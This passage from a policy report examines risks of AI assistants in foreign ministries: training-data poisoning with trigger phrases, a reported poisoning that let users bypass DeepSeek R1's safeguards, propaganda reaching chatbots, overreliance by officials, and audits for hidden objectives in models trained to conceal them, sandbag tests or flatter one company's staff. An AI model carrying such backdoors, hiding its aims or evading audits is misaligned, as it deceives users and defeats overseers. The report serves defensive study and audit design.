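Someone with no access to a supplier or a ministry can still publish text and wait for a model to train on it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much text that would take. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase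 with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

The trigger in this experiment made the models produce gibberish or, in a related test, switch from English to German. It did not change their opinions, so the result does not prove that 250 web pages could corrupt a model's view of the world, although people often cite it as proof. No other document in the training text shows what should follow a made-up trigger phrase, whereas a false claim about Ukraine has to compete with millions of pages that contradict it. The false claim's share of the text may therefore matter after all. Further training on clean text also weakened the language-switching trigger.

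Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack on a deployed model. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model, and the text let users get around R1's safeguards. The account Banerjee and Aarne cite is partly Pliny's own. It suggests that a single outsider can affect a commercial model, but the attack again involved a trigger, not a slant in political advice.

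States may be making a more ambitious attempt to influence language models. According to investigations summarised in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for language models than for human readers. The TildeOpen developers excluded the network from their own model's training text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

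Text in the archive does not necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. The same method retrieved nothing from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most of a Chinese network's articles never entered the archive because the crawler could not read the way its pages loaded. Llama's training data also ended before most Pravda articles existed. Even if a model can recite an article when given its first sentence, it may still reject the article's claims when asked about them.

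### The Pravda dispute

Outside text can also reach a model when the assistant searches the web, which is called retrieval. Most of the argument about Pravda concerns retrieval, although people on both sides often speak of "grooming" models, which suggests training.

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55 percent of answers, debunked them in 48.22 percent and gave no response in the rest (infoDOCKET, 2025). *LLMs grooming or data voids?* then put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly and found that they repeated false claims much less often. It criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. It attributed the problem to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have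 published little, so that a search turns up whatever exists.

Three studies in 2026 continued the debate over whether chatbots spread Russian propaganda. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. In December, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reported a larger, automated study, which found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When the chatbots presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

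| Study | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | A mix of widely debunked and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | 50 lurid claims from one sanctioned source | 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Contested claims on subjects with little coverage | About 70% |

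These figures conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70 percent of its answers about neglected subjects and 1 percent of its other answers, and that 5 questions in 100 concern neglected subjects. It would repeat propaganda in about 4.5 percent of its answers overall. Greene and Shapiro are probably right that an ordinary user will seldom see Kremlin claims. A desk officer may see them more often, because the job can involve asking what happened last night in a border village that no international newspaper has mentioned.

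Data voids also don't rule out manipulation, because they explain why a chatbot cited a page but not why the page was there. Planted text is most likely to work in a void, and propagandists can create one by inventing a story that no honest outlet has had reason to cover. Lawfare describes cases where models pick up claims that have spread through fringe sites and cases where someone deliberately writes for the models.

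The Demos study also found that 31 percent of answers dealt with the subject without revealing that their source was under sanctions. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, and had offered it only through its developer interface, not in ChatGPT. That is less reassuring for a ministry, since institutions often build assistants through such interfaces, and StateChat reportedly moved to the larger GPT-4.1. An assistant that searches only the ministry's cables would not find the Russian site directly, but it could find an embassy's summary of the local press that repeats the site's claims under an ambassador's name.

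### Four causes of the same page

In one version of the attaché case, the assistant predicted that the neighbour would expel a single diplomat in reply, and did not mention that the neighbour had closed a consulate the last time. A search that missed half a cable could by itself explain the omission, and so could any one of the four routes.

The desk officer would receive the same page in any of four cases. The assistant might have learned during fine-tuning that officers accept recommendations more readily when the risks look small. A contractor working for a third country that would profit from the quarrel might have trained the model to play down the neighbour's likely retaliation. An employee of the supplier, tired of complaints about vague answers, might have added an instruction to give one clear forecast and omit minor complications. Or someone might have set up a dozen websites with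 the story that the previous dispute ended after one expulsion, and an embassy might have copied it into a cable.

Even an officer who spotted the omission would have little reason to suspect more than a mistake. Suppose a model with a planted preference leaves out the consulate 90 percent of the time and an ordinary model does so 30 percent of the time. The omission then triples the odds that someone has tampered with the model, but if the officer had put those odds at 1 in 1,000, they are still only 3 in 1,000.

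Most of the evidence that could separate these causes is outside the page. A history of the system prompt would show the employee's edit, and a list of retrieved documents would lead to the embassy's cable and perhaps to the websites. Neither record would show an aim that training had left in the model, by accident or design. Like a country bias, such an aim might show up only in a comparison of hundreds of answers, for example if the assistant regularly cited disputes that ended quietly and left out those that did not.

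## How well do officials check what a model tells them?

An official who reads one page at a time cannot compare hundreds of answers, but most policies on AI depend on that official to catch its mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight "the safeguard every regime relies on". Experiments have found both automation bias, in which reviewers accept a machine's answer against better evidence or without checking, and algorithm aversion, in which they reject an answer they should have trusted.

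### An experiment with 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had ten more rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, a "team member" then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random. Participants were told that this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it was extensively tested or still in testing. They could keep their first answer or switch.

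Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the rate varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent in the middle and fell to 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course could turn a ministry's sceptics into people who trust AI too much. But the study did not assign participants to learn about AI, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. There is also little data at the top end, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly.

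Switching can be the right choice, because someone who never switched would have ignored good advice as well as bad. Among the participants with the least confidence in their own ability, those with more background in AI made better use of its corrections, and their accuracy rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. Experience may therefore improve people's judgement of advice as well as making them defer less. People also defer to other people, and the extensively tested human analyst changed more answers than any other adviser.

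### Soldiers, analysts and diplomats

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that the cadets switched to a wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent. The pictures in these rounds contained enough detail to refute the wrong answer.

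The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and concludes that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That comparison looks doubtful because the cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, the same as the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch.

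More encouragingly, cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' training may explain this, but they were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice answers right against the public's 52 percent, and they took the survey three years later. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

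*Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a system that recommends targets. The personnel showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. This is good evidence that over-trust is not universal, but readers may be less suspicious of a summary of last month's cables, where the stakes are less obvious than in a recommendation to strike.

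Intelligence analysis is closer to a desk officer's work. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 30 participants half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria using 50 news articles, a third of them unrelated to the attack. Participants who could use an AI tool to search and summarise gave better answers than those with an ordinary keyword search, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. The experiment did not test whether people caught the tool's errors, and one author worked for the AI company Aleph Alpha. In another experiment, 32 US intelligence analysts took a 30-minute lesson on AI-generated images. Their accuracy in telling these images from real photographs rose from 72 to about 81 percent, mostly because they mistook fewer real photographs for AI-generated ones.

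No published experiment appears to have tested whether serving diplomats catch errors in a model's analysis. There is reason to expect diplomats to do better than the public. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice answer wrong. An officer who has followed a country for ten years will also often recognise an invented precedent.

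But that officer also has expectations, and may check least when the assistant confirms them. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* found that participants overrode an algorithm when evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. An officer who has watched a neighbour's hostility for years could accept a hostile reading of its behaviour in much the same way. Expertise may also become scarcer. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, a critical essay by a member of The Foreign Service Journal's editorial board, argues that managers who want efficiency may see the experts best placed to check AI as the most expendable. It also cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. The combination did poorly on decisions and well on creating content, and an action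 memorandum involves both.

### What a slanted assistant does to its user

The wrong advice in the aircraft experiment was random, but a biased assistant errs in the same direction each time, and its users may come to share its bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed, and their later judgements became more biased.

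Writing with a slanted assistant has a similar effect on opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant configured to argue for one side, which affected both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, found the same shift with autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, on which many people already hold firm views. Mor Naaman, who worked on the research, told Science News that few people realise chatbots are pushing them towards a view.

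A longer experiment at first seems to contradict these results. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 people use a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, then assigned them to different versions for another eight. One version covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. On a hypothetical ballot proposal for a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, while the single conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was statistically significant but still tiny.

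The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A desk officer's assistant would not have this difficulty, because the officer asks about the dispute directly and wants a full answer.

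A side test in the same experiment comes closer to the officer's situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The table gives each effect in standard deviations and as the position to which someone in the middle of the range of opinion would move, assuming a bell curve.

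| Kind of persuasion | Shift | New position of a person at the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument when an opening arose | 0.034 | 51st percentile |
| A task of discussing the subject with a slanted chatbot | 0.168 | 57th percentile |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 64th percentile |

About three-fifths of the effect in the side test remained three weeks later. Experienced officers would probably change their views less than these participants, who had no professional knowledge to draw on, but officers new to the country might change theirs as much. Users of the covert chatbot rated it as more biased than other users rated theirs, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is too little suspicion to serve as a safeguard.

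A slanted assistant can also affect advice without changing anybody's mind. Jakesch and colleagues found the slant in the text as well as in the survey, and in a ministry the text goes to the minister. Some ministers also use chatbots before there is a text to review. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* cites a Lithuanian study in which ministers used chatbots to structure their ideas.

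### Four readings of 63 UN texts

A reviewer usually sees the result of an analysis but not the method behind it. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge compared four ways of finding the themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI. In this kind of analysis, the reader labels important passages and groups the labels into themes.

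| Method | Result | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The deepest reading, including unstated assumptions | All of it |
| A statistical model that finds words occurring together | 14 rough topics, with no quotations | Work out what the topics meant |
| A customised GPT-4 with a written protocol | 713 labels, each with a quotation | Check the labels and build 12 themes from them |
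| A script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes | Set the rules that merged the 57 into 9 |

All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, but they differed in speed, cost, depth and how much control people had over the interpretation. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among them. The study had no correct list of themes to score the methods against, and such a list may not exist. Turobov and Coyle's preference for the second-to-last method in the table, with analysts developing the themes, is therefore also a judgement, though a sensible one, because that method's quotations let a reader check each label.

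The most automated method left an important decision to whoever wrote the merging rules. Suppose a ministry runs a year of cables about the neighbour through a similar script. One rule keeps "closure of consulates" as a separate theme, and another merges it into "routine diplomatic friction". Every quotation could be accurate under either rule, but a minister would probably notice the risk of retaliation only under the first. The desk officer may not know the rule exists. Turobov and Coyle want each department's accountable officer to approve the method in use and acknowledge its trade-offs. A later inquiry could then at least ask that officer why the ministry read its cables that way.

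### Why review weakens in practice

Careful checking takes up the time that AI assistants are supposed to save. If an assistant gets one claim in 50 wrong and an officer needs five minutes to check each claim, finding one error takes more than four hours on average. An officer who must deliver a memorandum by evening will check a few claims, find them correct and stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

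Officials may check a more accurate assistant less carefully because they stop expecting errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate assistant can still be the better choice if fewer errors get through overall. For example, if errors fall from 10 percent of claims to 2 percent while the share that officials catch falls from 70 percent to 20 percent, the errors they miss fall from 3 percent of claims to 1.6 percent.

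Fluent prose also makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. A human drafter who has not understood a cable often writes a vague or clumsy paragraph about it, and an experienced reader notices. A model's paragraph can be just as smooth when it is wrong. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns intelligence analysts about AI's authoritative tone, as Kelsey Atherton warned diplomats.

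Clearance by several offices is meant to catch one officer's lapse, but it works less well when each office assumes that another has checked. Suppose three offices clear a memorandum, and each would catch a false claim half the time if it checked properly. If all three check properly, the claim gets through one time in eight. If each checks properly only one time in five because it relies on the other two, the claim gets through 73 percent of the time. Both figures would be higher if the offices tended to miss the same errors, as they would in the attaché case, where they would all read the same two pages without the underlying cable.

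Discussing a model's output in a meeting may not help officials check it either. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites a foreign policy experiment in which groups judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did and revised their judgements less when they received new information. Officials who discuss an assistant's alarming forecast together could become harder to correct.

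### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Officers can write down their own answer before they open the assistant. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. This only reduces the problem, because the participants in the aircraft and faces experiments had all committed to an answer first and many still changed it. Even so, the written answer lets the officer see afterwards what the assistant changed.

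The officer should keep that note out of the prompt. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data with known answers and found that the models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pushed towards a particular one. If an officer types "I think we should expel the attaché" and the model agrees, its agreement is very little evidence that expulsion is the right choice.

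Asking the assistant to explain its answer is a weaker check than it seems. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem unaided. In the experiments in *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes or criminal reoffending with advice from an AI. Adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how far they relied on bad advice. A link to the relevant page of a cable is more useful than more explanation, because the officer can open it and see whether the claim is there.

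An officer with no time to check 50 claims can usually check the two that would reverse the recommendation if they were false. In the attaché case, one of these is the forecast of a single expulsion in reply. Checking it means reading the whole cable, including the page on the consulate, and separately searching the archive for cables the assistant did not cite.

A ministry can also appoint someone to argue against the draft, though the evidence that this helps is mixed. In a 2024 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, a language model that argued against an AI's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups decide when to rely on the AI. Older work by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated better thinking than people playing devil's advocate. A ministry would therefore do better to choose a colleague who already doubts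 the case for expulsion than to assign the role to whoever is available.

That colleague should start from the security service's assessment and the original cables, and write a short view before reading the memorandum. This could take half a day, so a ministry could do it only for decisions that are hard to reverse. A dissenter who started from the assistant's page would probably argue about its three options and might never learn about the consulate.

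## What can an audit of a model find, and what can it miss?

A colleague who checks a memorandum against the original cables may notice that it omits the closure of a consulate. To learn whether the assistant regularly omits such facts, and why, a ministry needs an audit. In an audit, people who did not build the model or do not depend on it systematically examine the model or its use. They can question the model from outside, study its training data or internal workings, or look at how the institution uses it. Each approach needs different access and may miss faults that another would easily find.

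### Kinds of audit

Questioning a model from outside requires little more than a user's account. Auditors send many prompts and compare the answers, as in the test that swaps Russia for Turkey. Some suppliers also let them write the opening words of an answer for the model to continue, which can bring out text the model would not otherwise produce. Questioning can measure a bias without explaining it. It can expose a hidden objective only if the objective affects the answers to the auditors' questions.

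Auditors can study the training data only if the supplier hands it over. If a contractor had trained the model to play down a neighbour's retaliation, auditors might discover this within an hour of reading the contractor's examples. But pretraining text can run to trillions of words, and harmful examples can look harmless, as the number sequences in the distillation experiments did.

Studying a model's internal workings requires its parameters, which companies that sell closed models do not normally give to customers. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these lists into components, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects, such as government regulation. Auditors can also use a technique called steering, in which they add numbers to the activations to push the model towards, say, more honest answers,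 and see what changes.

An audit of how the institution uses the assistant needs the ministry's cooperation but little from the supplier. The auditors read the system prompt and its history, check which archives the assistant searches, interview staff, and compare finished memoranda with the cables. This would probably have been the most useful audit at the command that produced the report on the Chinese ship, because the analyst was able to send out the chatbot's flawed answer about the cargo as a standard intelligence report.

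The four possible causes of the missing consulate show why a ministry may need more than one approach.

| Why the assistant left out the consulate | Where auditors would have the best chance of finding out |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning rewarded pages that officers accepted | Comparison of many answers, and the rule that scored them in training |
| A contractor planted a preference | The contractor's training examples |
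| The supplier's employee changed the system prompt | The history of the system prompt |
| Invented websites misled an embassy | The cables that the assistant retrieved, and their sources |

### The blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to conceal. The objective concerned reward models, which score a model's answers during fine-tuning in place of human raters. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model then exploited others that they had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a few separate habits.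 The researchers also trained it not to disclose this aim when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Three of the four found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026); the team that could only send prompts failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, examining the model with sparse autoencoders, and getting it to write the user's side of a conversation. The last method can work because a model trained to conceal something when it answers as an assistant may still produce that information in another role.

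The result supports giving auditors deep access, but less firmly than people sometimes suggest. Only one team worked without the parameters and data, so its failure could partly reflect skill or luck. The other teams also had an advantage that real auditors may lack, because the training data contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. If an assistant learned to omit awkward facts because officers preferred shorter pages, no document would describe that aim.

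A later game supports the same conclusion. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that questioning models from the outside was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests. Human teams are scarce, and nobody can play such a game again after learning the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors, which can repeat the same search many times.

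### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for such agents to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these behaviours, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, matters directly to a foreign ministry.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned the behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. Others learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown it. The researchers then used two methods to stop the models from disclosing the behaviour. The milder method trained them on evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised revealing answers. These combinations produced 56 models.

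The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with each target model and, in most trials, use one additional tool. It listed ten guesses at the end of each trial, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent ran 16 trials on each target model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
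| A helper model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that set up conversations for the target to write as the user | 53.2% |
| A helper model that wrote varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internal workings, though they need more control over the input than a normal chat window allows. Without the helper model, they were no better than chat alone, mainly because the agent seldom used them well. Tools that examine the model's internal workings raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger concealment training. These results are consistent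 with the human teams' success, since the teams also had training data and presumably used their tools better than a small model did.

One of the hidden behaviours was to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it. When the model being audited had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditing agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. On the models with milder concealment training, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 searches of one version and 14 of 16 of the other. An assistant could similarly single out officials of one country, and auditors who always posed as ordinary users would not see it.

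More information sometimes made the searches worse. When the agent read the summaries from Petri, it asked the target only about a third as many questions, and in half of those searches it used the questions to test ideas from the summaries. It therefore missed behaviours it would normally have found. Steering models towards honesty often led them to admit to faults they did not have.

The training method affected the agent's success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3 percent of searches of the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent of the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These rates overstate how useful the results would be to a ministry, because a ministry that received ten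 guesses would not know which to believe. All 56 models had a behaviour to find, so the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would report a problem in a sound model.

A clean result from such an audit may therefore offer little reassurance. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has a hidden objective, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If such audits find 22 percent of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8 percent. If they find 87 percent, the rate for the best tool on the easiest models, the chance falls to about 1.5 percent. The ministry would not know which rate applied to its model. Better auditing agents should raise the rates, but a more capable model may also be harder to audit than these deliberately altered ones.

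### How many answers are enough?

Measuring a bias is easier, because the auditors already know what to look for. Suppose a ministry's assistant chooses the more forceful of two options in 50 percent of crisis scenarios. The supplier updates the model, and the ministry wants to detect a rise to 55 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real rise of that size. The number of answers it needs from each version is

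*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 reflects the 5 percent risk and 0.84 the 80 percent chance. With 0.50 and 0.55, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560.

| Rise that the ministry wants to detect | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 65% | About 170 |
| 50% to 60% | About 380 |
| 50% to 55% | About 1,560 |
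| 50% to 52% | About 9,800 |

A program can count multiple-choice answers in minutes, but people would need 260 hours to read 3,120 full pages of advice and judge how forceful each was, at five minutes a page. The formula also assumes that each answer comes from a different scenario. If the ministry uses 156 scenarios ten times each, and answers to the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, then 1,560 answers contain about as much information as 420 independent ones. Giving both versions the same scenarios recovers part of the lost information, because differences between the scenarios then cancel out. A ministry that runs the test separately for 40 countries should expect two false alarms even if nothing has changed.

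Some faults should never occur, such as citing a cable that does not exist. If the true fault rate is *p*, the probability of *n* faultless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,560 faultless answers, the ministry can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.2 percent. But if each of StateChat's 62,000 users asked one question a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 120 faulty answers daily.

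The limit also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose a model plays down the risk of retaliation in 70 percent of its answers about one neighbour and behaves normally otherwise. That is roughly how often Lamerton and Roger's models acted on their planted loyalty when the conditions were right. The desk officer for that country would receive slanted answers every day. But if one test prompt in 10,000 concerns that neighbour, an audit with 1,560 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of producing no slanted answer at all. The auditors would need about 43,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one, and they would still have to recognise it.

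Twenty prompts about that neighbour would produce about 14 slanted answers. A ministry should therefore take test prompts from the real work of every desk rather than from a general collection. This works for triggers that auditors can guess, like a country's name. It offers little protection if whoever planted the trigger chose something no tester would use, such as a particular date or an odd phrase.

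### How the State Department tested StateChat

The State Department's playbook contains one of the few accounts of testing that a foreign ministry has published. According to an online version, which ChatGPT compiled from the original, about 150 people tried the first StateChat over several weeks, including AI specialists, cybersecurity and governance staff, and experienced users of such tools. Their main job was to find out whether the assistant was secure, worked properly and deserved a larger trial.

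The department ran three kinds of test on each major release of the prototype. Functional tests covered heavy loads, security controls, access for people with disabilities, and whether a change had broken something that worked before. Performance tests covered accuracy in context, misinformation, cybersecurity and reliability, among other things. In user tests, groups of future users tried early versions to see whether they met real needs.

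Evaluators from outside the development team also examined StateChat before its launch. They assessed seven characteristics: whether it was safe; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; fair while remaining accurate in context; accountable and transparent; and valid and reliable. Their tests covered ten categories of risk tailored to diplomacy. The playbook lists these evaluators among the department's internal partners, so they were not independent of the institution that wanted the assistant.

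None of the tests the playbook describes specifically targeted foreign policy bias or hidden objectives. The fairness tests could have compared advice about different countries, and the misinformation tests could have included foreign propaganda. The ten risk categories could have covered either subject, but the account of the evaluation doesn't name the categories or give any scores, failures or sample prompts. The department may have done more testing than it published, particularly since details of security tests could help an attacker. Still, outsiders have no evidence that anyone checked whether StateChat recommends harsher action against some countries than others.

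The 150 testers could not have answered that question just by using the assistant. Each would have seen a few answers to different questions, and detecting a 5-point difference between countries requires asking matched questions and counting the answers. StateChat has also reportedly changed models since then. Tests of its security controls may remain valid after such a change, but a measurement of the old model's leanings is weak evidence of the new one's, so a ministry would have to repeat that measurement whenever the model changed.

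### Who examines the suppliers?

A ministry that buys a commercial model can question it, but depends on the supplier, or on outsiders the supplier admits, for any deeper examination. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late for problems that arise during training or internal use, and reveal little about a company's own procedures. A model may also detect a test and behave differently. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking a place inside a company, but the risk of detection affects every test that relies on questioning.

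In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators roughly employee-level access. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and public concern was high. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive such access. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

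Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its assessments. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

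Some evidence suggests that METR uses its freedom. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In this case Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could learn that evidence was missing but could not check it.

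OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. They involve four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes the organisations' tasks and quotes the parties at length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details of each organisation's own terms.

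| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; they may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks; no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
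| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

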